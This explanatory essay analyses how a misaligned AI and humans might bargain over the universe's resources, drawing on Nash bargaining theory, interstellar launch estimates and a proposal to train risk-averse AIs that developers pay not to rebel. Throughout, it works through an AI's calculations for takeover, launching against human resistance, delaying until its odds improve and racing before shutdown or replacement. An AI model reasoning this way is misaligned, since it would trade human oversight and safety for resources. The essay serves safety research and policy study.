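Rausser and Simon argue that economists have stated the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining too broadly. In Nash's theory, only aversion to gambles that might end in breakdown or a similarly bad deal weakens a bargainer. They show that someone can be more averse than another person to every other gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent.

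For example, suppose humans value every galaxy equally until they have half the universe, and want no more after that. They would never risk their half to win the rest, even at 99% odds. Humans with γ = 0.5 would stake half the universe on winning all of it if their chance were above 71%. Yet if disagreement leaves both sides with nothing, the humans who want only half the universe get half, and the humans with γ = 0.5 get a third. The humans who want only half refuse more of these gambles, but until they reach half, they are as eager for each additional galaxy as a risk-neutral party would be.

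The split therefore depends heavily on where human utility flattens out. If humans had no use for more than 1% of the universe, Nash's solution would give them 1%. That split would be very unequal, but these humans would have no complaint about it.

Volij and Winter raise the more basic objection that it is unclear why attitudes to risk should affect the outcome when the agreed split involves no risk. They replace expected utility with the risk weighting described earlier and keep utility linear in money. Two risk-averse players who get nothing if they disagree then split the money equally in Nash's solution, however risk-averse each of them is. This suggests that the usual result comes from the diminishing marginal utility of money rather than from a dislike of gambling as such.

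The objection is weaker when disagreement means war, because war is itself a gamble. Suppose humans weight risks by squaring their chance of winning, like the earlier agent. War is then worth 22.5% to them, the same as for humans with diminishing utility (γ = 0.5). Nash's solution gives them 38.8%, the middle of the range of deals both sides prefer to war, compared with 37.8% for the humans with diminishing utility. They lose almost as much as those humans, but only because their reservation share is lower.

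Even in Volij and Winter's theory, risk aversion reduces a player's share when each rejected offer might end the talks. So if the risk of breakdown is the main reason to settle, the AI should get more from risk-averse humans under either theory.

### When the deal itself is risky

Risk aversion usually reduces a player's share, but it can be an advantage when a deal might leave that player worse off than no deal at all. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers such deals, in which a more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept the risk.

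Suppose humans would keep 20% of the universe for certain without a deal, while a deal has a 10% chance of leaving them with nothing. Humans with linear utility would need a promise of at least 22% to sign. With γ = 0.5 they would need 25%, and with γ = 0.1 they would need 57%.

If the alternative is instead the evenly matched war from before, and the deal still has a 10% chance of failing, humans with linear utility would need a 50% share to accept the deal. Those with γ = 0.5 would need only 28%, and those with γ = 0.1 about a quarter of 1%. Risk aversion again weakens the humans' bargaining position, because war is a much bigger gamble than the deal.

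Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990) found in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* that a bargainer's risk aversion doesn't always help the opponent when both the deal and disagreement are risky. Li and colleagues explain that it is more likely to help the opponent if the deal is fairly safe and disagreement is very risky, and more likely to hurt the opponent if the deal is the riskier of the two. They also prove, for a common family of utility functions, that it always helps the opponent if the deal carries no risk.

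### A fixed claim for humans and the rest for the AI

A fixed fraction of the cosmic endowment is a gamble even if both sides keep their promises, because nobody knows exactly how large the endowment is. That uncertainty matters to risk-averse humans but not to an AI whose utility is linear in resources.

Suppose the endowment is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its expected size. If humans get 40% of whatever there is, they get either 20% or 60% of the expected total. With γ = 0.5, this is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 37.3% of the expected total. Humans would therefore prefer a guaranteed 38% if the AI offered it, and the AI would then get 62% of the expected total on average, up from 60%.

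Li and colleagues state that if one party is risk-neutral and the other is risk-averse, an efficient deal puts all the risk on the risk-neutral one, just as an insurer takes over a client's risk. Humans would therefore get a fixed number of galaxies first, and the AI would get whatever was left. If there turned out to be fewer galaxies than that number, humans would get all of them.

The AI is risk-neutral, so it can take on the risk in a deal without being worse off. As long as such a deal is possible, the exceptions from the last section matter little. Risk aversion then makes war worse for humans without lowering the total value of the best deal. Li and colleagues find that this increases the surplus from a deal and helps the risk-neutral side.

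But humans might gain by keeping the risk. *Prudence in Bargaining* (White 2008) finds that a risk-averse player typically receives more on average when their payoff from a deal is uncertain, because the risk makes them bargain more patiently. For some players, the increase more than makes up for the risk. The effect resembles people saving more when their future income is uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that the endowment is equally likely to be 80% or 120% of its expected size, humans have γ = 0.5, and both sides get nothing if they disagree. If the AI bears the risk, Nash's solution gives humans a fixed third of the expected endowment. If the AI must instead take a fixed payment and humans get the rest, the AI receives about 63% and humans average 37%. Humans value that risky share as much as a certain 34.3%, so they gain the equivalent of one percentage point, while the AI loses about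 four.

This only works if the two sides settle who bears the risk before they negotiate the shares. The two amounts, 34.3% and 62.8%, add up to only 97.1%. Both sides could do better if the AI took back the risk and they divided the remaining 2.9%, so an AI that saw this would offer to do so.

### What happens when people bargain

Early laboratory tests supported both the usual result and its exception for risky deals. But for the sums at stake in those tests, risk aversion may have mattered less than focal points, which are outcomes that stand out to both sides, such as an equal split.

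A later experiment, reported in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In it, 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs over a pie worth €20 on average. One student in each pair would get a fixed payment, and the other would get whatever was left once the size of the pie was known. They had four minutes to agree on the payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Each student played ten rounds with changing partners and later chose between lotteries and certain sums, which let the experimenters estimate how risk-averse each student was.

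| Possible pie sizes (equally likely) | Average agreed fixed payment | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| €20 for certain | €10.16 | 4.2% |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% |

As theory predicts, more risk-averse students got worse terms in both roles, but the effect was small. Students with the fixed payment received about €1 less if their γ was 0.5 rather than 1, while the Nash formula predicts a drop of more than €3 against a linear opponent. When the pie was certain to be €20, nearly every pair that agreed split it equally.

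Students who took the risk got compensation for it, as White's theory predicts. But Embrey and colleagues found that students who were less risk-averse than their partners gained the equivalent of about €0.63 from facing a risky pie, while the more risk-averse ones gained nothing measurable. The theory implies that the more risk-averse students should be the ones who gain overall. When other students could choose which of two pies to bargain over, they took the safer one about two thirds of the time.

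How students divide €20 is weak evidence of how an AI would bargain over galaxies. People may favor an equal split because they think it's fair, and a linear AI needn't care about fairness. It would still have to take the norm into account if humans were ready to fight for an equal split. In the running example, the AI would rather accept half the universe than go to war, since war is worth only 45% of the universe to it.

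The failed negotiations are more worrying. The failure rate rose from about 4% with no risk to 19% with the most risk, although every pair had possible deals that were better for both sides than no deal. Students with the fixed payment usually thought half the average pie was fair, while many of those bearing the risk thought they deserved more. An AI and humans could also disagree about what each side deserves for bearing risk, and a failed negotiation between them could lead to war.

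## When a risk-neutral agent would refuse a guaranteed share and launch

If talks fail, an AI that wants galaxies could start expanding between the stars without first conquering Earth, while humans tried to stop it. This contested launch differs from a war for control of Earth in two ways. The AI could gain distant galaxies without defeating anyone, by reaching them first. It might also gain only some of them, because humans stopped part of the expansion or settled other galaxies sooner.

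### The acceptance rule

Suppose humans offer the AI a share *s* of the cosmic endowment, and the AI thinks they will keep their promise with probability *q*. If they break it, the AI gets nothing. A linear AI values this offer at *q* × *s*. It values a launch at the share it expects to gain from launching, so it accepts the offer only if:

*q* × *s* ≥ expected share from launching

If the launch wins either everything or nothing, the right-hand side is *p*(1 − *d*), as it was for war. The smallest acceptable offer is then *p*(1 − *d*)/*q*. The paperclip maximiser that wanted more than half the universe follows this rule, with *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0 and *q* = 1.

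Suppose a launch has a 30% chance of success and the struggle destroys a tenth of the prize, so the AI's expected share from launching is 27%. The table shows the smallest offer that would stop a launch by an AI with linear utility, one with the utility function *x*^0.5, and a fully satiable one that wants only a tiny share.

| Chance that humans keep the promise (*q*) | Linear AI | AI with *x*^0.5 | Fully satiable AI |
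|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | a tiny share |
| 0.5 | 54% | about 32% | a tiny share |
| 0.25 | no offer is enough | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

In the bottom row, the linear AI would have to be promised 108% of the universe to make not launching worthwhile. When *q* is below 0.27, it would prefer launching to a promise of the whole universe.

The fully satiable AI cares only about its chance of getting the little it wants. That chance is *q* if it accepts and *p* if it launches, so it accepts even a very small share whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If it trusts humans too little to accept, offering more doesn't help. With a linear AI, a larger offer can make up for distrust, up to a point, but humans have to give up much more. If humans would certainly keep their word but the AI put the chance at only 50%, humans would have to give up 54% of the universe instead of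 27%.

The rule is harsher than it needs to be if a broken promise doesn't ruin the AI. Suppose it could still launch after a betrayal, with worse odds, and expected 10% of the universe from doing so. At *q* = 0.5 it would then settle for 44% instead of 54%. At *q* = 0.25, where no offer was enough before, 78% would do. An AI that gives up its ability to launch when it signs therefore needs a larger share than one that keeps some of it. (What would make a promise credible in the first place is a separate problem.)

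### Launches that partly succeed

Suppose a launch has a 30% chance of winning everything, a 50% chance of winning a fifth of the universe and a 20% chance of winning nothing. The AI's expected share is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so a risk-neutral AI turns down a guaranteed 35%, even though launching has a 70% chance of leaving it worse off, with a fifth or less. Humans who counted only the 30% chance of total victory would think 35% was generous.

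An AI with the utility function *x*^0.5 would value the same launch at about 27% and accept the 35%.

Partial success can make a satiable AI harder to satisfy than a linear one. If a fifth of the universe is far more than the satiable AI wants, this launch gives it what it wants 80% of the time, so it will reject any promise it thinks humans are less than 80% likely to keep. If an AI thinks humans are 60% likely to keep a promise (*q* = 0.6), a linear one would settle for a promise of two thirds of the universe, but a satiable one would launch no matter what humans promised. To prevent that, humans would have to hand over the small share it wants in advance, but they would give up little.

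Human attitudes to risk also matter less if a launch usually has a middling result. Suppose humans have γ = 0.5, hold whatever the AI doesn't, and lose nothing to fighting. Here are three launches that each give the AI 40% on average:

| Result of the launch | AI shares that both sides would accept |
|---|---|
| 40% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 40% to 64% |
| 30% chance of everything, 50% chance of a fifth | 40% to about 58% |
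| Exactly 40% for certain | 40% only |

The last row is less artificial than it looks. If the AI had a 40% chance of winning each galaxy and the outcomes were independent, it would win almost exactly 40% of 20 billion galaxies. A linear AI doesn't care whether the galaxies are won or lost together or independently. Humans care a great deal, because they risk ending up with nothing only if the galaxies are won or lost together. If the outcomes were independent, the AI would lose most of the bargaining advantage it gets from human caution, but a deal would also save much less.

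### What a launch would take

The best-known estimate of the effort involved comes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They asked whether a civilisation could send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy using only known physics and technology that looks achievable. They found that the energy needed was tiny on a cosmic scale. If the machines weighed 30 grams each, not counting the means of slowing down, collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy for the whole launch in 24 minutes to six hours, depending on the design.

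The six hours in the title cover only the launch. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, building the collectors that power it takes about 31 years. They treat 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit for the weight of each machine. At that weight, instead of 30 grams, the launch would use everything the collectors produced for 750 to 11,400 years. That is still short by cosmic standards, but it would give opponents much longer to respond.

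Speed affects the payoff more than energy does:

| Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Fraction of the number reachable at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | about 3% |
| 80% | 762 million | about 18% |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 100% |

Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion. At lower launch speeds, the number of galaxies reached falls faster than the cube of the speed, because these probes coast and lose speed relative to the matter around them as space expands.

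A launch can therefore succeed only partly even if nobody resists it. If an AI's probes could travel at only half the speed of light and others would take everything they couldn't reach, the AI would gain at most about 3% of the galaxies. A linear AI in that position should accept a guaranteed 4%. If nobody else were going to claim the rest, it could send faster probes later and would lose little by starting slowly.

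Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as much coarse dust between the galaxies, they say, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. That would reduce the number of galaxies within reach from billions to a few dozen. These would also be fairly close to home, where humans would have a better chance of contesting them.

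Their calculation shows that known physics doesn't rule out a launch. It doesn't establish the AI's chance of success, because nobody opposes the launch in their model.

### Could humans catch up?

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a group fleeing a dominant civilisation could leave so fast that, by the time anyone worked out which way it had gone, it would be too late to catch it. They think this is more plausible for a civilisation that already spans several star systems.

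Speed alone wouldn't protect the probes in this design from faster pursuers. If we ignore the expansion of space, a pursuer that left ten years later at 99.9% of the speed of light would catch a probe travelling at 99% after about 1,100 light years, still deep inside our galaxy. It would reach Andromeda about 23,000 years before the probe, so even a head start of centuries wouldn't keep the probe ahead over that distance.

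However, the pursuer may not be able to go faster. Jordan Stone notes in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that at around 99.9% of light speed, hitting a single grain of dust could destroy a spacecraft. If dust limits everyone to roughly the same speed, whoever leaves first stays ahead.

A pursuer fast enough to catch up with a probe must also be able to find it. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a mass exodus in every direction would leave some probes uncaught. They think the best way to prevent an escape is to reach the destinations first, by placing "police probes" across most of the universe. Opposing a launch already under way would then mean launching too, so the contest would look more like a race than a war.

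### The value of a head start at home

This race would begin in the Solar System. The first collectors would power the construction of more collectors, so growth would be exponential and a small lead could become a large one. In Stone's model, a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the leader had at the start to catch up, and one who started five years late would have to invest about 150 times as much.

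Stone argues that whoever dominated the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the Solar System. Without this energy, a party heading for the stars would travel slowly, and he thinks reaching even the nearest star in much less than a century would be extremely hard. He estimates that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future, competition in the Solar System about 30%, and competition beyond it almost none.

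If Stone is right, a contested launch is less of an alternative to war at home than it first appears. The AI's chance of a successful launch would depend mostly on whether it already controlled the Solar System or could stop humans from controlling it. The result would then be closer to all or nothing, and the simple expression *p*(1 − *d*) would be a reasonable estimate of the AI's expected payoff.

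These figures are weak evidence, though. Stone calls his timetable for building the collectors the subjective opinion of someone who has spent a decent amount of time on the subject, and he hasn't published the model behind it. One reader objected that because a one-year lead would be decisive, no party with the necessary technology would let a rival have one. If everyone started together as a result, the AI might win only part of the prize. Another reader suspected that growth on Earth could produce a winner before anyone expanded into space, in which case the contest would end before there was a launch to bargain about. A third pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist yet.

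### Attack and defence between the stars

A head start is worth more if the first to arrive can hold what it takes. Millidge's analysis, which favoured the defender, was about mature civilisations in different galaxies. Stone considers neighbouring star systems at several stages of settlement. A new settlement would have few defences, so he expects attackers to have the advantage for perhaps the first 20 years. Once the settlement had built enough collectors, he thinks it could defend itself with about a fifth of the attacker's energy, and possibly as little as a twentieth. He expects defenders to benefit both from the advantages of distance that Millidge described and from being able to repair damage easily.

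Stone presents the 1:5 ratio as his personal opinion. Analysts disagree even about the space around Earth, where they can study real satellites and weapons. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, Townsend (2020) argues that the common belief that attackers have the advantage in orbit is mistaken, and that it pushes states into self-defeating policies and worsens their rivalry. It would be strange to be more confident about the balance between attack and defense among star systems than in orbit.

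Suppose Stone's estimates are roughly right and both sides travel at the same speed. A 20-year lead at launch would still be a 20-year lead on arrival, which is about as long as a settlement would need to become defensible. Each side would then keep the galaxies it reached first. If both launched at the same time with equal means, each would get about half, and neither would face much of a gamble.

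This would be good for risk-averse humans. In an even race that neither side could stop, they could expect close to half the universe without a deal, so they would have little reason to accept less. But if only the AI could launch, strong defences would protect its gains, and it could get nearly everything without fighting.

If attackers have the advantage instead, an early lead is worth less, since a stronger rival can later take galaxies the AI has already settled. More of the prize would also be lost in fighting. Both effects would lower the share the AI expected from launching and make it more willing to accept a guaranteed share.

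### Waiting for better odds

So far the AI has had two options, to accept the guaranteed share or to launch now. It could also refuse and launch later, since a delay of a few decades would put almost no galaxies out of its reach.

RAND published a study of military first moves in space in 2023. According to New Space Economy's summary, *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023), the advantage of moving first should be measured against what the mover could expect from waiting, which depends on how the adversary responds. An AI deciding whether to launch can also wait, so the right-hand side of the acceptance rule should be its expected share from launching at the best time, which may not be today.

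Suppose the AI's chance of success will rise from 30% now to 60% in 20 years, and a struggle would destroy a tenth of the prize at either date. Such a change over time in each side's chance of winning is called a power shift. A launch today is worth 27% of the universe, and one in 20 years is worth 54%. An AI that was sure it could still launch then would reject any guaranteed share below 54%, even if it didn't intend to launch now, so peace during those 20 years wouldn't show that it was satisfied with what it had.

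The danger of waiting is that the AI may lose its chance. Humans might shut it down or replace it, or another AI might launch first. In this example:

- With no such risk, it needs 54% to settle today.
- With a 1% risk each year, it needs about 44%.
- With a risk of about 3.4% each year, waiting is no better than launching at once, so it needs 27%.

A risk higher than this would make the AI launch immediately unless it got an acceptable offer. Humans who threatened to replace it soon would therefore lower the share it would accept, but they would also make it choose sooner. If its odds were getting worse, it would have the same reason to hurry. Humans could then gain by dragging out the talks, and an AI that noticed this would have to set a deadline.

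Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar pressure between civilisations. Each might be content to leave the universe empty but fear that another would seize it and use its resources against them. Expansion takes few resources, so each could reduce this risk by expanding first, and each would know that the others were reasoning in the same way. These civilisations may never have met, but humans and an AI could talk and watch each other, which would make it easier for both to hold back. If they suspected that a third party was about to launch, however, both would have a reason to hurry, even if galaxies were moving out of reach only slowly.

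The AI might also learn by waiting whether a launch would work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a launch is sure to succeed and a 70% chance that it is sure to fail, and the AI will soon find out which. If humans kept an offer of 20% open throughout, the AI could launch if it learned that it would succeed and accept the offer otherwise. Waiting would then be worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the universe, so the AI would refuse any smaller share today. But if humans also learned that a launch would fail, they would know the AI was no longer a threat and could withdraw the offer. Without the offer, waiting is worth only 27%, the same as launching blindly. So an open-ended offer makes a linear AI more likely to hold out, and an offer with an expiry date works better if the AI believes the date.

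### A launch that leaves humans the Solar System

The AI could also launch and leave the Solar System alone. If humans wanted nothing beyond it, they would lose nothing they cared about and might not think the launch worth resisting. With little resistance, the AI's chance of success would be close to 1, so an AI that values resources linearly would refuse any offer much smaller than the whole universe outside the Solar System. Humans could agree to give it all of that and be no worse off by their own standards.

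This case requires humans who are far more easily satisfied than the risk-averse humans in the earlier examples. The Solar System contains one star out of roughly 10²² within reach. If the whole universe has a utility of 1, the Solar System has a utility of only about 0.006 for humans with γ = 0.1. They would therefore resist the launch if they had even a 1% chance of stopping it and taking everything, though they would lose the Solar System if they failed. If the AI left them the whole Milky Way, they would resist only if their chance was above about 9%. The Solar System alone would be worth half as much to them as the universe if γ were about 0.014.

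Power functions may describe people badly at such extremes. But someone can be very cautious about losing half the universe and still not be content with one star.

The AI has a strong reason to spare the Solar System at first. By giving up one star in 10²², it might persuade humans not to fight. If this raised its chance of success by one percentage point, it would gain about 10²⁰ times what it gave up.

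That reason disappears once the launch has succeeded. A linear AI still values one more star, however many it has. Strong defences might not deter it. On Stone's 1:5 ratio, overcoming one well-defended star might take the output of five. A thousand-year war would then use 5,000 years' worth of a star's output to win a star that could shine for billions of years more. The AI would leave humans alone only if an attack was likely to fail, would ruin what it was trying to capture, or would make it lose something elsewhere.

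Humans who wanted only the Solar System would therefore have to compare the risk of losing it if they let the AI leave with the risk of losing it if they resisted. If they thought they had a 95% chance of keeping it by letting the AI leave and a 90% chance by resisting, they should let the AI leave. If they expected the AI to come back and take the Solar System, resisting early could be safer, even though they had no use for other galaxies.

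A settled galaxy might be dangerous even for a civilisation that no one attacks. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that some accidents or weapons could destroy a civilisation spanning a galaxy. His examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. He thinks it almost inevitable that, among many independent settlements with no effective government over them, one would eventually cause such a disaster. In *3 stages of competition*, Stone says he is about 60% sure that these dangers are real and would be inevitable under some kinds of uncoordinated expansion.

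His argument is weaker against a launch by a single AI, because it depends on large numbers of independent actors. Armstrong and Sandberg expect direct launches to distant galaxies to need only two or three generations of probes, which would leave little opportunity for the probes' goals to drift apart. A universe run by one AI might be less prone to such accidents than one settled by many separate groups of humans, though humans would then depend on that AI's continued restraint.

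Satiable humans might therefore want to control galaxies for safety. Even a civilisation with no other use for the universe could send Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes everywhere to prevent threats. Humans who needed only one star to live well might still refuse to let the AI have the others.

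## Would an advanced AI value cosmic resources linearly?

An AI that values resources linearly will hold out for a larger share than a risk-averse one. In the running example, with even odds and a tenth of the prize lost in a war, a linear AI won't accept less than 45% of the universe. If its utility were *x*^0.5 instead, matching that of humans with γ = 0.5, it would accept anything above 22.5%, and Nash's solution would split the universe equally instead of giving the AI 62%. The division therefore depends heavily on whether an advanced AI would value the last galaxy as much as the first.

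### Why its values might be linear

An AI values resources linearly if two conditions hold. Its goal must add up over copies or places, so that a second paperclip factory counts as much as the first, and each extra unit of resources must produce the same amount of whatever the AI wants.

The condition on production is easier to meet in space than on Earth. On Earth, a mining company digs up the best ore first, so each additional tonne costs more. But an AI that can build something in one galaxy can build it again in a similar one, unless the parts have to work together, as in the largest single computation.

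Whether an AI values cosmic resources linearly also depends on whether it values a second copy of something as much as the first. An AI that wants as many paperclips, happy minds or copies of itself as possible values each one equally. An AI that wants to prove a theorem needs to prove it only once, and one that wants to follow its developers' instructions may need very few resources.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, because people and governments get diminishing returns from most resources. An AI need not have diminishing returns, so it might be more willing to gamble on gaining control of the world. This argument shows only that an AI could lack human caution.

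An AI could also have a mixture of goals. Suppose a fraction *w* of its total possible utility comes from goals that a tiny share of the universe would satisfy, and the rest rises linearly with its share. If it had an even chance of winning everything in a costless war, it would accept a guaranteed share of (0.5 − *w*)/(1 − *w*). These figures are illustrations:

| Part of the AI's utility that is easy to satisfy | Smallest share it would accept |
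|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% or more | a tiny share |

If an AI has a few modest goals alongside a linear one, the modest goals won't much reduce what it demands in a bargain unless they make up a large part of what it cares about.

### Goals with a ceiling

Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011) that most goals an AI might have would make it risk-averse in resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. Salamon illustrated this in a talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, with an AI that wants up to *n* copies of a particular genome.

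If *n* is small enough that a trillionth of the universe is enough to make all *n* copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If *n* copies would fill the universe, the AI prefers the gamble, which gives it 100 billion times as many copies on average.

If making *n* copies takes more than about a fifth of one galaxy, the AI will prefer the 10% gamble to the trillionth. But humans can offer more than a trillionth. An AI that could use at most 1,000 galaxies would accept 100 galaxies, or one part in 200 million of the endowment, in place of the gamble. Humans can therefore satisfy an AI that has a ceiling with a small share of the endowment, unless the ceiling is itself a substantial fraction of it.

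An AI with a low ceiling might still want the universe in order to protect what it has. Suppose a deal for a small share gives it a 90% chance of keeping its *n* copies permanently, and control of everything would raise this to 99.9%. It would fight only if its chance of winning were above about 90%. Security therefore gives it a reason to fight mainly when it is very likely to win, or when it expects to be unsafe under the deal.

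### Goals larger than the universe

The obvious exceptions to Shulman's claim are goals with no upper limit, or with a limit far beyond what the universe can hold. Salamon argues that even an AI with such goals may not value ordinary resources linearly.

Salamon's argument starts from the possibility that physics is stranger than it appears and would allow access to vastly more resources, perhaps through something like a wormhole. The AI might think this has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being true. But if the new resources were, say, 10³⁰ times as large as the known universe, that chance would be worth ten billion known universes on average. The AI would then value ordinary galaxies almost entirely for doing physics experiments. Salamon thinks the ability to do these experiments doesn't rise in proportion to the resources available, so the AI would be fairly risk-averse about how many galaxies it gets.

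For example, if it took ten times as many galaxies to double the chance of a breakthrough, the AI would value a 50% chance of getting the whole universe as much as a guaranteed tenth of it. It would be easier to satisfy than an AI that valued resources linearly, but much harder to satisfy than one that saw no value in resources beyond a small amount.

Each step of this argument is open to doubt:

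- Experiments might not have diminishing returns. If finding the new physics were a matter of searching, and each galaxy had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of success, all 20 billion would have about a 2% chance between them. The second ten billion would add almost as much to this as the first, and the AI would be nearly linear again.
- The AI might have to compete for the new resources. If whoever found them first got them all, and each side's chance of being first equalled its share of the galaxies, the AI's utility would again rise in a straight line with its share.
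- The AI has to take a 10⁻²⁰ chance seriously. Salamon compares this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. An AI that ignored such small chances would go back to valuing ordinary galaxies for what it could build in them.

The argument shows that an AI with an unlimited goal need not value galaxies linearly, but gives little reason to expect that such an AI won't. Relying on nonlinearity for safety would also be strange, because humans would be sharing the universe with an AI determined to try the most extreme physics experiments it could.

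Salamon mentions impatience as another possible source of restraint. An AI that cared only about its reward in the next second would never plan an escape that took longer, and it would have no use for galaxies millions of years away. But she warns that the AI might tamper with the clock its designers used.

### The price of a linear AI and of a cautious one

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse, rather than rely on risk aversion arising by itself. The training is meant as protection in case the systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

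Thornley and MacAskill's linear AI, which demands more than half the universe to cooperate at even odds, also demands a lot for small favours. Suppose humans want it to settle a mathematical conjecture that matters for AI safety, and doing so would cut its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. They calculate that humans would have to promise it almost 2% of the universe, or nearly 400 million galaxies. The promised share *s* benefits the AI only in the 51% of cases where it doesn't end up with everything anyway, so 0.51 × *s* = 0.01, which gives *s* = 1.96%.

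They compare this AI with the one described earlier, whose utility from *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). The earlier AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning that it is equally cautious at any level of wealth. It would want $1.99 for the same proof.

Stopping it from rebelling altogether would cost the $394 mentioned earlier, if it saw a 51% chance that humans would pay. The calculation goes as follows:

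1. A successful rebellion brings enormous wealth, so its utility is practically 1. A failed one leaves the AI with nothing, which has a utility of 0. At even odds, rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5.
2. Cooperation brings a payment of *z* dollars with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*z*)).
3. The AI cooperates if this is more than 0.5, which means that e^(−0.01*z*) has to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51.
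4. Taking logarithms, *z* has to be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. The next whole dollar is $394.

In general, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln[*q*/(*q* − *p*)], where α is the number multiplying wealth in the exponent (here 0.01). The table compares this minimum with what a linear AI would demand when *p* is 0.5 and fighting destroys nothing.

| Chance that humans pay (*q*) | CARA AI | Linear AI |
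|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 | 50% of the universe |
| 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 50.01% | $852 | 99.98% |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough | the whole universe at 50%, no offer below that |

Even when *q* is barely above *p*, the CARA AI costs less than $1,000. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens or even thousands of times more, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's preferences. If copies of the AI don't care about one another's wealth, humans would have to pay each of them.

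Making the AI even more risk-averse would create a different problem. An extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly. An AI with α = 0.01 would choose the honest work.

An AI could be almost risk-neutral about dollars and still be risk-averse enough about galaxies to prefer a settlement to war. Suppose its utility were 1 − e^(−1000*x*), where *x* is its share of the universe. It would treat gambles over a few thousand galaxies almost exactly as a linear AI would. But it would accept a 51% chance of receiving about 0.4% of the universe instead of fighting a war with a 50% chance of winning all of it.

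### Objections and replies

**The AI might be too powerful.** If a CARA AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay, it will rebel whatever they offer. Salamon likewise argued in 2011 that deals are possible only with AIs strong enough to be a threat but not so strong that they expect to win easily. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will come first, including earlier versions of the same AI in training, and that humans could pay them to help align the more powerful ones.

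In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen objected that the proposal might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. This is a serious limitation if the AI's power is growing, because small payments stop working once *p* exceeds *q*. Humans then gain only the time before that happens and whatever work they buy in the meantime.

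**A cautious AI might be less useful.** Mallen argues that an AI running a company with trillions of dollars can't do the job well if it is very risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are similarly cautious about their own money, so funds design bonuses that reward them for making bolder choices with the fund's money.

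This works less well if nobody can tell good work from bad, which is often the case in alignment research. Mallen thinks developers could buy work only as good as they could measure. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing some of the work or paying for it later, once people can evaluate it. A payment five years away would have to be about $633 instead of $394. Paying later also assumes that people will eventually be able to judge the work, and bad alignment research could do damage before then.

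**Outsiders might bribe or threaten the AI.** If its developers can buy it for $394, someone else might be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a CARA AI cares more about how credible an offer is than about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay and an outsider is at most 50% likely to, it will prefer $394 from the developers to the whole universe from the outsider. But if it thought the outsider was 53% likely to pay, about $290 would be enough to win it over.

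Threats may be harder to deal with than bribes, because the CARA function has an upper limit but no lower one. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, the AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Anyone who could credibly threaten it with losses would have great power over it.

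Thornley and MacAskill argue that this fear of very bad outcomes need not lead the AI to take over to prevent them, because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would remove. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success leaves a 10% risk. Cooperation leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips, which makes the catastrophe about 51 times less bad for it. Cooperation is therefore as bad as a 9.998% risk of the full catastrophe, just below the 10% risk under rebellion. This argument works only if the AI still gets paid and can spend the money when the catastrophe happens, and someone making a threat could try to prevent that.

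**The AI might reason its way out of risk aversion.** Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks foolish, and a clever AI might decide to stop. Some kinds of risk aversion do weaken when an agent considers many gambles together. An agent with no other wealth and a utility of *w*^0.5 would value a coin toss for $100 at only $25, so it would take $40 instead. But it would value 100 independent tosses at about $4,990, and would take them over $4,000 for certain. If it treated its choices as one long series, it would be almost risk-neutral in practice.

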